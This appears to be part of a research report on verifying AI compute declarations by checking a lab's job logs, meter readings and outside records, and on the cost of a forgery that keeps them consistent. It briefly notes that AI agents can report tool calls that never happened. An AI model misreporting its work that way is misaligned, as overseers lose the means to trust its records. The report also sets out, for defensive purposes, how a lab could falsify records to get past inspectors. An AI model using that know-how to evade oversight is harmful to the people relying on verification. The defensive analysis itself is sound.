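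*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 4 million jobs on two Meta clusters over 11 months. On the larger cluster, 60% of jobs finished normally, 24% stopped with an error, and 10% were stopped to free machines for more urgent work. Hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for almost 19% of the running time, because jobs that use more machines are more likely to fail.

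These proportions vary from lab to lab. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a Japanese cluster where failed jobs used only 0.3% of the accelerator time, and jobs that users canceled used more than any other kind. Large jobs used most of the time there too, with 3.3% of jobs taking up 73.3% of it. A log of similar-sized jobs that nearly all finish successfully would look unlike the logs from any of these clusters, but a failure rate of 5% or 30% is weak evidence either way without the lab's own earlier logs for comparison.

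Time limits also affect the distribution of job lengths. Meta's research clusters stop any job after seven days, and other sites use shorter limits. Users often request round time limits, such as one hour or one day, so jobs that run out of time pile up at those lengths. An inspector would have reason to ask about a log without this pattern.

Human schedules also show up in machine records. *A Large-Scale Study of Failures in High-Performance Computing Systems*, by Schroeder and Gibson, covers 23,000 failures over nine years at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Machines failed about twice as often at the busiest hours as in the quietest part of the night, and nearly twice as often on weekdays as at weekends. Schroeder and Gibson attributed this to heavier and more varied use. Invented jobs spread evenly across the week would lack this cycle of use, but so would an honest log of work by AI agents,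 which run through weekends.

### How often large training runs fail

Meta's training of Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, is the best-known benchmark for failures in AI training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 accelerators. Operators had planned 47 of them. The other 419, the figure MLCommons cites, were unexpected failures, or 7.8 a day. About 78% of these had confirmed or suspected hardware causes.

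A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a recurring training job on about 32,000 accelerators. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites much higher figures for a ByteDance system with 9,600 accelerators. The table puts these on a common scale, assuming eight accelerators per server where the source doesn't give the rate directly.

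| Source | Servers | Failures counted | Failures per 1,000 servers per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Up to 2,048 | 419 in 54 days | 3.8 |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 4,000 | 678 | 2.3 |
| Lablup | 63 | 17 in 55 days | 4.9 |
| Kokolis and colleagues, larger cluster | About 2,000 | 30-day averages over a year | 2.5 to 17.5 |
| *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, on ByteDance | 1,200 | 38,236 in three months | About 350 |

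ByteDance's failure rate was about a hundred times Meta's, presumably because its count includes many faults that never stopped a training run, rather than because its machines were that much worse. Meta's own rate varied sevenfold over the year within one cluster, and it sometimes rose because engineers had added a health check that found faults they had been missing. Inspectors therefore need to know how a lab defines a failure, and when it last changed its checks, before they compare its rate with anyone else's.

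### A log with failures that are too even

Suppose a lab says it did a permitted training run about the size of Llama 3's, and its log lists failures averaging 8 a day over 54 days. If the failures were independent random events, the variance of the daily counts would be near 8, but in the lab's log it is 3.

Inspectors can measure the shortfall with a dispersion statistic:

(number of days − 1) × variance ÷ mean = 53 × 3 ÷ 8 ≈ 19.9.

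If failures are independent, this statistic averages 53 and roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 53 degrees of freedom. The chance of getting 19.9 or less would then be about 1 in 100,000.

A person who types 7, 9, 8, 6 and 10 because each looks like "about eight" will easily produce counts this even. A simple program can too. If it picks a whole number from 5 to 11 each day, with equal chances, the counts have a mean of 8 and a variance of 4. The statistic is about 26.5, and independent failures would produce a value that low roughly once in 1,000 runs.

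Real failure counts usually vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts, so the lab's even counts are more suspicious than this calculation suggests. *Annual Interruption Rate as a KPI, its measurement and comparison* (2019) explains that if one failure makes another more likely soon afterwards, failures bunch together and the counts vary more. In the Los Alamos data, El-Sayed and Schroeder (2013), in *Reading between the lines of failure logs*, found that a server in one group of systems had a 0.31% chance of failing on a random day but a 7.2% chance in the 24 hours after a failure.

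The effect on other servers was much weaker, and across a whole system it was too small to be statistically significant. But daily totals vary for other reasons. Schroeder and Gibson found that the number of failures on one day helped predict the number on later days. The weekly cycle in their data would also add variance. If weekdays had twice as many failures as weekend days and the average was still 8, this cycle alone would raise the variance from 8 to about 12. A single training run that works around the clock would probably have a weaker cycle.

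Inspectors should first rule out the innocent explanation that the log combines scheduled restarts with random failures. If the lab restarts its run five times a day on a schedule and has an average of three random failures a day, the combined daily count has a mean of 8 and a variance of 3, as in the example. The lab can easily show this, because the scheduled restarts should come at regular times and match a maintenance plan.

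A forger can pass the dispersion test by drawing the daily counts from a Poisson distribution. Inspectors can then count failures by server instead of by day. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators withheld a server from training. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers. A forged log that spreads failures evenly across all servers would lack this concentration, although an AI model trained on the lab's old logs might reproduce it.

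Genuine job logs can contain regular patterns caused by software. Lablup's system automatically retried failed jobs, and the middle half of the intervals between attempts fell between 10 and 11 minutes. On one of Meta's research clusters, a job on 1,024 accelerators failed and restarted 35 times. Meta's scheduler keeps the same job number after a restart, so genuine logs can also contain repeated job numbers.

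### Which tests suit a job log

Leading-digit tests are mostly unsuitable for job logs. Daily failure counts that average 8 rarely fall outside the range from 2 to 16. If they follow a Poisson distribution, only about 1% begin with 2, while Benford's law predicts 17.6%, so a genuine log would fail the test badly. Utilization can't exceed 100%, and at Acme it stayed near either 0% or 100%, so far too many readings would begin with 9.

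Run times look more promising for Benford's law, because a job on Meta's research clusters can last from a second to a week. But the one-week limit cuts off the longest jobs, and thousands of similar evaluations have run times near a few typical lengths. Benford's law might suit a list of accelerator-hours for many unrelated projects, if the lab has enough of them. Even in psychology, Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen (2016) left Benford's law out of their combined test in *The value of statistical tools to detect data fabrication* because they expected it to be of little use.

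| Test | Where it might work in a lab's records | Honest records that could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading digits | Accelerator-hours of many unrelated projects | Failure counts, utilization, capped run times |
| Last digits | Run times recorded to the second | Rounded times, or times taken from a monitor that reports every 15 seconds, as Acme's did |
| Too little variation | Daily failures or job submissions | Scheduled restarts, daily quotas |
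| Duplicated sequences | Detailed power or temperature readings | Automatic retries, repeated evaluations, idle machines |
| Impossible summary values | Monthly averages and totals | Reports that leave out some days or jobs |

The tests also need enough data. At the example site, a fictitious run with the hidden run's failure rate would have about 43 failures in 45 days. That is enough to detect a restart at noon every day, though a 24-hour limit on jobs could also cause that pattern. A single fictitious job that supposedly served customers for 45 days without a restart would give the tests almost no data.

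### Running many tests

An inspector who runs enough tests will eventually find something odd in an honest log. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Testing each of the example site's 1,250 servers separately at the same rate would flag about 60 of them by chance.

Kobak faced the same problem with 237 countries and territories, 100 weeks and two sets of figures, or 47,400 tests. At a 5% threshold, chance could have produced more than 2,000 flagged weeks. He therefore listed a country only if it had at least 15 flagged weeks, or four in a row. He calculated that a country had a 0.0007 probability of meeting this criterion by chance, so he could expect far less than one false listing across all 237.

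Inspectors should choose and record their tests and thresholds before opening the log. If they notice an unexpected pattern, they can check for it in months they haven't yet examined. A test's actual false alarm rate can also differ from its nominal rate. *Using statistics to detect potential data fabrication (WCRI 2015)* reported that one test with a nominal 5% rate misclassified 8% of presumably genuine psychology results as fabricated. Inspectors can set a better threshold by running each test on undisputed logs, preferably from the same lab.

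### Cleaned logs and invented logs

Labs often tidy their records before using them, and tidying can produce the same signs as invention. An analyst might drop jobs shorter than five minutes, which would remove more than half of Acme's jobs and make the rest look far more successful. Software may fill a gap in the monitoring data with an average, so that the readings barely vary for several hours. Staff may correct old entries, as operators at Los Alamos did when they later discovered the cause of a failure.

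Kobak thought deliberate tampering was the most likely explanation for the smooth death counts, but noted that officials might have moved deaths between days without malicious intent. Similarly, a statistical test can detect smoothing in a job log but can't show why it happened. Inspectors should therefore ask the lab for the original database and the rule used to clean it, then apply the rule themselves. The result should match the lab's cleaned log entry for entry. If the log was invented, there will be no original database unless the lab forged that too.

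### The missing experiment

A search found no published study that had applied these tests to job logs from computer clusters. The closest was *Benford's Law Applies To Online Social Networks* (2015), which found that the numbers of friends, followers and posts on several websites followed Benford's law, and suggested using the law to find suspicious accounts. Schedulers and the seven-day limit affect job logs but not friend counts, so this result is weak evidence about whether job logs follow the law.

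Researchers could fill the gap fairly easily because the Acme logs are public. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* describes a psychology study that could serve as a model. Participants deliberately fabricated 39 sets of results for a well-known experiment, and researchers compared them with 36 presumably genuine sets. For job logs, cluster administrators could invent a month of entries, and analysts could try to distinguish it from genuine months. The administrators should include people who know the statistical tests, since a lab falsifying its logs would probably employ such people.

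## Estimating the cost of a consistent forgery

A lab that expects inspectors to make all these comparisons needs a consistent forgery, meaning false records in several systems that agree with one another. Nobody has measured what that would cost at an AI lab. Even a rough estimate is useful, though, because it shows which safeguards a lab could get around for the price of a few engineers. The cost has five parts:

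cost to the lab = falsifying its own records + outsiders' cooperation + silence of the people who know + computing given up + (chance of being caught × loss if caught).

Time isn't a separate part, but it determines how many people have to work on the records at once.

### False books from the first day, or edits after notice

A lab can decide before a hidden run starts what its records will show. It then keeps an accurate set alongside the false one, because engineers still need to know which machines are broken. At the example site, the false books would have to cover at least eight kinds of record inside the lab: the job log, chip telemetry, server meter readings, switch counters, the servers' own logs, access records, storage records and backups. One program can produce all eight from a single invented account, as Madoff's programs did for his trades, so the records agree automatically.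 Suppose three engineers spend three months writing the program and one of them maintains it through the inspection period. At an illustrative $500,000 a year each, that comes to

(3 engineers × 3 months + 1 engineer × 3 months) × $500,000 ÷ 12 = $500,000.

The false books are cheap compared with the $4.3 million it would cost to rent the accelerators for the run. Keeping the two sets of books separate is harder. At the failure rate assumed earlier, the hidden run would have crashed about 43 times. If 78% of the crashes had hardware causes, as in Llama 3's training, about 33 faults would have occurred on servers that the false books list as idle. Some of those faults would have produced repair tickets and warranty claims, and the manufacturer keeps its own copy of the claims.

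The lab could instead keep accurate records and edit them only when it learns that inspectors are coming. It then has no forgery to maintain, and nothing to falsify if nobody inspects. But the eight kinds of record already agree, so every edit to one has to fit the other seven, which makes 28 pairs to check. If each system took 20 person-hours to falsify, all eight would take 160. With 24 hours' notice, seven people would have to work around the clock. With two hours' notice, it would take 80 people, who could hardly coordinate their edits. The 20 hours is a guess and may be too low, since the students who had two weeks to alter one computer still left traces.

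| Part of the cost | False books from the first day | Edits after notice |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying the lab's records | About $500,000 | About $40,000, if there is time |
| Outsiders | Must cooperate throughout the run | Must change records they already hold |
| People | A few forgers, who must stay silent for years | Many forgers, recruited within hours |
| Time | Rarely a limit | The main limit |
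| Computing given up | Possibly large, if the lab disguises the run | None, because the run is over |
| Effect of daily hash deposits | Small | Usually fatal to the forgery |

Money hardly limits either approach. The main obstacles to keeping false books are outsiders and the need for long-term secrecy, while the main obstacle to late edits is time.

Disguising the hidden run could be the most expensive part of the forgery. The most effective disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested needed 93% to 267% more computing, which at $2 per accelerator-hour would add $4 million to $11.5 million to the cost of the run. It would also raise the run's electricity use from 2.4 GWh to between 4.6 and 8.7 GWh. If the lab left the run out of the log, the disguise would make the gap between the log and the utility's readings two to four times as large, so a disguise makes sense only if the log includes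 the computing under a false label.

### The obstacle at each source

The table shows what a lab would need to make each source at the example site agree with a false job log. "None" means the source wouldn't contradict the log anyway.

| Source | Run left out of the log | Run logged as customer inference |
|---|---|---|
| Job log and access records | Inside access | Inside access |
| Chip telemetry, switch counters, server logs | Inside access | Inside access |
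| Server meters owned by the lab | Inside access | Inside access, for detailed readings only |
| Drive wear counters | Money | Money |
| Daily hash deposits | Inside access before midnight, an outsider's cooperation after | The same |
| Backups held by another company | An outsider's cooperation | An outsider's cooperation |
| Utility's meter readings | An outsider's cooperation | None |
| Carrier's traffic totals | None | Money, or an outsider's cooperation |
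| Customers and their payments | None | Outsiders' cooperation |
| Chip supplier's serial numbers | None | None |
| Payroll | None | None |

The simplest way to get rid of a drive's wear counter is to replace the drive. Replacing all 2,000 drives in the 250 servers would cost about $1.2 million at an illustrative $600 each, and the supplier would have a record of the order.

If the lab leaves the run out of the log, the utility's records are the main outside obstacle. Falsely labeling the run as work for customers would explain the power use, but the lab would then need customers who don't exist. A lab could avoid both problems by logging the run as permitted training of the same size. It could then forge almost every row with inside access alone, except for any backups and deposits that outsiders hold.

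### How many people would know

Baker and colleagues list the employees who would have information about each kind of violation. If a lab falsely declares its work, these employees include the researchers and engineers on the project, the officials who ordered or coordinated the deception, and the specialists who defeated any technical checks. Undeclared work at a known site adds the staff who manage the cluster. An undeclared site adds many more people, including construction and maintenance crews, chip and energy suppliers, and finance, purchasing and legal staff.

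The RAND list names kinds of employee but doesn't estimate how many of each would know. For a sense of scale, the paper counts 287 listed contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. The lists aren't comparable with one another and probably leave out data center staff. A hidden run that reused existing code and data would need far fewer people. For the example site, assume ten researchers and engineers, three managers, three forgers and six cluster staff, or 22 in all. If each had a 5% chance of telling inspectors within a year, the chance that at least one did so would be

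1 − 0.95²² ≈ 68%.

If each had only a 1% chance of confessing, the chance of at least one confession would be 20%. Both figures assume the 22 people would act independently, but a lab would choose its most loyal staff, and one person's confession could prompt others.

Evidence from company fraud gives mixed support to the idea that large conspiracies leak. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a study of 2,402 cases, reports that tips exposed 43% of them, and that 34% of the tips came from outside the organization. Reconciling accounts exposed only about 5%. But frauds with more perpetrators did not end sooner: those with one, two, and three or more all lasted a median of 12 months. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with eight months for those by ordinary employees.

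These cases were all caught, and most involved people stealing from their employer. A lab's hidden run would be more like the frauds by executives, because management would be giving the orders and a tip to a manager would achieve nothing. Staff would need a way to reach inspectors directly. Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit a building the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like everyone else's.

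Whistleblower rewards can raise the cost of keeping people silent. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips contribute to. On a $100 million fine, the minimum reward would be $10 million, or 20 years' pay for an engineer earning $500,000, and the lab would have to worry that any of the 22 people might report it. Baker and colleagues warn that rewards also encourage false allegations, and suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the tip.

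### AI-generated documents

Forged documents were common before AI made them easy to produce. In ACFE's cases, 39% of frauds involved newly created false physical documents and 28% involved electronic ones. In a survey by ACFE and SAS, a company that sells fraud-detection software, 75% of respondents said that document forgery with generative AI was rising, according to Retail Banker International. Only 7% of the 713 respondents thought their organizations were more than moderately prepared for AI-fueled fraud, according to Security MEA's *Deepfake Fraud Surges as Only 7% of Organizations Are Truly Prepared*. The survey figures are opinions rather than counts of forgeries.

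Researchers have begun to measure how well people and software spot AI-generated documents. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 people and five AI models on 935 AI-generated and 300 genuine receipts. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on photographed documents and AI-generated versions of them, with each detector set to raise false alarms on 5% of genuine images.

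| Judge | Forgeries caught | Genuine documents wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 people, receipts | 77% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, receipts | 97% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, receipts | 81% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano, receipts | 53% | 6% |
| Grok 4, receipts | 99.9% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Scout, receipts | 11% | 2% |
| Six image detectors, photographed documents | 5% to 59%, depending on the detector | 5% |

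The figures for people are approximate, because Zhang and colleagues inferred them from ratings of how realistic each receipt looked. The best models did well mainly because they checked the arithmetic. The generator drew the numbers as pictures, so the items often didn't add up to the total, and the researchers expect this clue to become less useful as generators improve. In a later test with a newer generator, people identified altered documents only 50.1% of the time, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

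Suspicion can also lead people to mistake genuine records for forgeries. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people called genuine receipts synthetic in 51.3% of cases, often because of ordinary creases and warped paper.

Some specialists are less worried about AI-generated forgeries. One contributor to an ICAEW article for accountants had yet to see a convincing AI-generated receipt. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2025) found that open-source image models could imitate the look of identity documents but not their structural and forensic details.

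The experiment closest to an inspection used loan applications. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents replaced the name and account details in 47 genuine financial documents to make 134 forged files for three fictitious applicants. Three experienced loan reviewers each checked one applicant's files without knowing that anything was false. Only 14 of their 132 judgments (10.6%) raised a concern that reflected a real alteration, and all 14 were based on identifiers that disagreed.

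| Mismatch left in the file | Judgments | Valid concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Within one document | 23 | 9 |
| Only between documents | 78 | 5 |
| None | 31 | 0 |

Three reviewers are too few for a reliable rate, the test included no genuine files, and the researchers have ties to a company called Scam.ai. But the result in the bottom row is what one would expect, because a document that contradicts nothing gives a reader no inconsistency to find. The middle row should concern inspectors more, because reviewers missed nearly all the mismatches between documents. A program that compared account numbers could have caught many of them, so AI and simpler software should also reduce the work of checking.

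Unlike a paper document, a job log has no fonts or creases to examine, so a forger needs only plausible numbers that fit the other records. Engineers have legitimate reasons to generate such numbers, including testing a scheduler before they install it. A forger could use a model like the one in *From Servers to Sites* to calculate meter readings for a false log. The model's typical error is under 5%, which is no larger than the error inspectors would have to allow for. It is unclear whether experts could distinguish a whole set of generated cluster records from a genuine one.

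### What AI does not make cheaper

AI therefore seems likely to make it much easier to forge consistent paperwork, but not to falsify meter readings, records in outside custody or witness accounts. At the example site, agents that did nine tenths of the editing would cut 160 person-hours to 16. One person, rather than seven, could then finish within a 24-hour notice period, so notice periods set with human forgers in mind may be too long. Agents would not help the lab take back a hash it had already deposited or lower the count on the utility's meter.

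Some of the records that AI can write most easily, such as code histories, agents' transcripts and approval notes, show who directed the work. AI agents working in a lab could also write false entries that no person ordered, since agents can report tool calls that never happened. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) tries to detect this error.

Records held by an outside party such as a utility can still be falsified, because clerks correct entries when customers give good reasons. A lab with convincing AI-written repair reports might persuade a clerk to make a false correction without bribing anyone. Inspectors should ask for the original readings along with every later correction.

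A forger could also use AI to imitate an outside party. In the ACFE and SAS survey, 77% of respondents said that deepfake attacks, which use fake audio or video of real people, were increasing. A forged voice could defeat a telephone check with a bank or utility, so inspectors may have to confirm the few most important replies in person.

There may also be fewer witnesses in the future. Baker and colleagues expect that automation could reduce the number of people needed to develop AI, though managers, data center staff and people who oversee AI systems may remain. If agents replaced the ten researchers and three forgers at the example site, nine people would know, and at a 5% chance each, the probability that someone talks would fall from 68% to 37%. This would especially weaken a limit on automated research, because the more research a lab illegally hands to agents, the fewer people can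 report it. As a possible remedy, Baker and colleagues mention requiring that AI systems that do engineering be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A lab could remove that training, but whoever did so would be another potential witness.

### Deterrence without certainty

Inspectors don't need to catch every forgery to discourage one. Cankaya takes a condition from cryptography, in which cheating is deterred when

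chance of being caught × loss if caught > gain from cheating.

Suppose the hidden run is worth $50 million to the lab and a proven violation would cost it $200 million. Any chance of detection above 25% should then be enough to deter it, and the earlier example with three independent sources gave 66%. At 66%, the expected penalty would be $132 million, far more than the $500,000 the lab would spend on false books.

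The condition needs a correction if inspectors sometimes punish honest labs, because deterrence depends on how much cheating increases a lab's risk of punishment. If an honest lab has a 10% chance of suffering the same penalty by mistake, inspectors need to catch more than 35% of cheats to deter cheating as well as they would without such mistakes. False accusations therefore weaken deterrence, besides being unfair.

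Cankaya notes that a lab has to get past every layer of checks each time it cheats, while inspectors need to catch it only once. If each run had an independent 20% chance of exposure, five runs would have a 67% chance. But he adds that an attacker can practice in secret on a copy of the inspection system. A method that works once is then likely to work again, so five runs might be little riskier than one. Deterrence also weakens if a lab can plausibly blame whatever inspectors find on a malfunction.

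The larger problem is that the gain may exceed any available penalty. If a state thought a secret model would give it a military lead worth far more than $200 million, even certain detection would not deter it. Inspections could still help by exposing the run early enough for other states to respond, but a delay like the 23-month median for executives' frauds would be much too long for a run that takes 45 days.

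### Inputs nobody has measured

Most of the numbers in this estimate are invented, and some would be easier to measure than others.

- The hours needed to falsify each system could come from an experiment. Administrators could try to remove a run from the records of a test cluster, once with weeks to prepare and once with a day's notice, and with and without AI agents.
- The same experiment could give the chance that each source exposes the forgery, if a separate team then inspected the cluster. It would also show which sources tend to fail together.
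- The chance that an accomplice talks is much harder to study, because the conspiracies that kept their secret don't appear in anyone's data.
- The price of an outsider's cooperation probably varies too much for a useful average. A utility clerk and a state-owned carrier have little in common.
- The loss if caught depends on penalties that no agreement has yet set.
- The gain from a hidden run depends on what the resulting model can do, and the lab will usually have a better idea of that than the inspectors. Inspectors who have to guess should try several values, including one too high for any penalty to outweigh.

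## Deciding what a mismatch means

Honest labs will probably produce most of the mismatches that inspectors find, because a data center's meters, logs and bills serve different purposes and nobody has much reason to make them agree exactly. Inspectors need a procedure that stops dishonest labs from explaining away every mismatch without punishing honest labs for careless record-keeping.

### Ordinary causes at a data center

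The table lists some common causes of mismatches, with illustrative sizes for the example site over 90 days. The third column shows how each cause would look to an inspector who converts electricity use into accelerator-hours.

| Cause | Example | Apparent undeclared accelerator-hours | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter error | The utility's meter reads 0.5% too high | 90,000 | The utility's calibration records |
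| Test jobs | Technicians run 50 repaired servers at full load for two days, outside the scheduler | 19,000 | Repair tickets |
| Failed hardware | A job crashes, but its programs keep 800 accelerators busy for 12 hours | 10,000 | The servers' own logs |
| Maintenance | Staff switch off 1,000 accelerators for three days | −20,000 | The maintenance plan |
| Contractors' work | Builders test a 200-kilowatt cooling unit for 30 days | 130,000 | The contractor's invoice and the visitor list |
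| Wrong unit | A clerk enters server-hours as accelerator-hours | Over 11 million, because the logged total shrinks to an eighth | The original database |
| Wrong time zone | The log uses universal time and the utility uses local time | Close to zero, but many daily totals are wrong | Whether every day has the same shift |

Meter error, test jobs, failed hardware and the builders' cooling unit together create a mismatch equivalent to about 250,000 accelerator-hours, less than an eighth of the hidden run. Faults of this size could imitate or conceal only a much smaller run. An error in the inspectors' model matters more. If it underestimates the site's energy use by 5%, an honest lab will seem to have 940,000 undeclared accelerator-hours.

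Clerical mistakes can cause larger mismatches than any physical error. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes software that would compare exporters' reports on their customers with licenses and shipping records. According to the paper, the software would probably find duplicates and reports filed for the wrong facility, which officials would then review.

Inspectors who re-run a lab's declared work may also get different outputs for innocent reasons. Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to repeating inference exactly. For example, many programs choose words partly at random, and some models process a request differently depending on which requests arrive with it. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounded result. The lab can remove most of these differences by recording its random choices, keeping requests in their original groups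 and using whole-number arithmetic.

Hardware errors are usually a poor explanation for a failed re-run. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 spontaneous memory errors per billion device-hours. At that rate, we would expect less than one error in the example site's 21.6 million accelerator-hours. Meta's engineers found that a few faulty servers can produce far more errors, but in that case the failed re-runs should all come from those servers.

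### How much one flag proves

Suppose labs falsify their records in 1 site-month out of 100. A check flags 60% of the falsified months and 2% of the honest ones. In 10,000 site-months it would flag

100 falsified months × 60% = 60, and 9,900 honest months × 2% = 198.

Only 60 of the 258 flagged months are falsified, so a flagged month has a 23% chance of being falsified. The check is fairly accurate, but there are so many honest months that even its low error rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

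A second flag from an independent check raises the chance of falsification from about 23% to about 90%. Each flag multiplies the odds of falsification by 60% ÷ 2% = 30, so the odds rise from 1 to 99 at the start to 30 to 99 after one flag and 900 to 99 after two.

Nobody knows how often AI labs would falsify records, and the answer depends heavily on that starting figure.

| Share of site-months falsified | Chance of falsification after one flag | After two independent flags |
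|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 77% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 23% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 47% |

A credible tip from an employee raises the estimated chance of falsification at that site before any check is run, so a flag there should count for more than the same flag at a site chosen at random. A clean result is also weak evidence. If 1% of months are falsified, a month that passes the check still has a 0.4% chance of being falsified.

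A second check adds almost nothing if it shares the first one's fault. Suppose inspectors compare the job log with the utility's meter and then with the building's own meter, using the same wrong allowance for cooling both times. Nearly all 198 months with honest records will fail again, and the chance that a failing month was falsified will stay close to 23%.

An error in the job log can affect every comparison made with it. If restoring a database wiped out a week of entries, the power readings, switch counters and cloud bill would all disagree with the log. The three mismatches would show that the log was wrong, but not that anybody had falsified it.

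Inspectors also need to convert published error rates to the period they are judging. For example, Kimpson and colleagues' day-long check for disguised training in simulated power data had a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If that rate applies to each day of monitoring, an honest site would have at least one false alarm in

1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3% of months.

Even if the method caught every run that lasted all month, only about a quarter of the flagged months would be falsified, again assuming that 1 in 100 of all months is falsified.

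### How nuclear inspectors handle missing material

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with honest discrepancies for decades. The IAEA's safeguards glossary defines material unaccounted for as the difference between what a plant's books say it holds and what is physically there:

material unaccounted for = (stock at the start + additions − removals) − stock at the end.

The approach has four steps:

1. The plant measures its stock, and inspectors check the measurements and calculate the difference.
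2. They combine the errors in all the measurements into one uncertainty. The glossary gives an expected standard deviation of 1% for a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, and 25% for a store of mixed waste.
3. They compare the difference with a threshold based on that uncertainty.
4. If the difference is too large, they ask the operator for the cause and check the answer.

Even a 1% uncertainty can be a dangerous amount of material. At a plant that handles 800 kilograms of plutonium a year, one standard deviation is about 8 kilograms, the amount whose diversion the IAEA aims to detect. If inspectors only flag discrepancies above three standard deviations, material accounting alone would miss a theft of 8 kilograms about 98% of the time, so they also rely on seals, cameras and visits.

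Japan's Tokai plant shows how long the questions can take. In January 2003, a Japanese official said that the plant had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977, 206 kilograms less than expected, and blamed mainly poor measurements and miscalculations, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. The missing plutonium was enough for about 25 bombs. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported the government's explanation that April:

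| Where the plutonium went | Kilograms |
|---|---|
| Into liquid waste, some of it since turned into glass | 106 |
| Lost to radioactive decay | 29 |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 |
| Still unexplained | 59 |

The remaining 59 kilograms is about 0.8% of the 25-year total. The IAEA's 1% applies to one accounting period, so a gap below 1% over 25 years isn't necessarily acceptable. If the plant's errors had been independent from year to year, most would have canceled, leaving an uncertainty of about 14 kilograms, roughly a quarter of the gap. Errors that repeat every year don't cancel, and the ministry did describe a repeated problem, the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium forms in fuel inside a reactor.

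The IAEA remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The IAEA and Japan had agreed in 1996 to sample the liquid waste, and the IAEA reported differences in 1998. The question stayed open for about seven years. Treating the 206 kilograms as 25 hidden bombs would have repeated the mistake governments made about Iraq's unexplained remainder.

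A plant can also lose material without anyone taking it. *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), from the anti-nuclear group WISE, reported that 154 pounds (70 kilograms) of missing plutonium at Tokai-mura had collected as dust inside 17 sealed work cabinets. A spokesman said the operator had never expected so much to stick there.

### What carries over to computing

Under the IAEA's approach, inspectors should investigate any difference in the count of countable objects, but they expect some difference in loose material such as powder or liquid. Accelerators are countable, so inspectors should ask about even one missing serial number. Accelerator-hours are more like loose material, so inspectors should expect the totals to disagree slightly.

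Computing has no stable unit like the kilogram, however. A new chip may do several times as much arithmetic in an hour as an old one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes auditing cloud customers by the number of arithmetic operations they receive, which auditors would estimate from machine logs, bills and usage figures. But that estimate depends on how efficiently the customer's program ran. With chips that peak at 10^15 operations a second, the example site's hidden run could have used 1.6×10^24 operations at 20% efficiency or 3.9×10^24 at 50%. Better training methods also produce a more capable model from the same number of operations.

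The uncertainty is also much larger than the 1% the IAEA expects at a plutonium plant. Kimpson and colleagues' limit on the computing that a power record can't rule out ranges from 6% to 116% of a machine's capacity, depending on what else inspectors can check.

Nuclear inspectors can also add up the differences from several periods, and AI inspectors could do the same. Suppose a lab hides one standard error's worth of electricity in every 90-day period, too little to attract attention. After nine periods the excess is 9 standard errors. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty in that total is only √9 = 3 standard errors, so the excess is three times its uncertainty and hard to dismiss. But if the inspectors' model is wrong in the same direction each time, the uncertainty also grows to 9, and the total is no stronger evidence than a single period's difference.

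### What to do after a mismatch

Inspectors can follow five steps, and they should stop as soon as an explanation holds up.

1. Repeat the measurement. A second inspector redoes the calculation from the original records without seeing the first result, and checks the units, time zones and meter numbers.
2. Ask the lab for an explanation without revealing which source disagreed. At the example site, inspectors could ask what the site was doing from day 5 to day 60, and ask the same about a period with no mismatch. If they said that the utility's reading was 2.4 GWh too high, the lab could invent a cooling fault of exactly that size.
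3. Seek a third source that shares neither the job log nor the inspectors' assumptions. A real cooling fault would leave the server meters at idle levels, and it would not write terabytes to the drives of idle servers.
4. Widen the sample to more servers, more days and other sites. Baker and colleagues suggest more interviews and more frequent random checks in the suspect area. The IAEA sometimes orders a fresh count of a plant's whole stock, which is slow and expensive.
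5. Report the result, including the size of the mismatch, its uncertainty, the lab's explanation and the evidence for and against it.

The second step is hard on honest labs, because staff can't find a mistake if they don't know which record is wrong. Inspectors should write down the lab's first answer before showing it the mismatch. Each mismatch also needs a named person and a deadline, so that nobody can drop it the way an SEC official dropped Barclays' reply about Madoff.

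Baker and colleagues propose stronger measures for cases that stay ambiguous. Inspectors could have their automated tests output more than a yes or no, allow more people to read the lab's declarations and, as a last step, read the lab's code, which would give up confidentiality. They could also require the lab to switch off some or all of its accelerators during an investigation. This would guarantee that no violation was continuing on those machines, but stopping the example site for a week would lose 1.68 million accelerator-hours, worth $3.4 million at $2 an hour.

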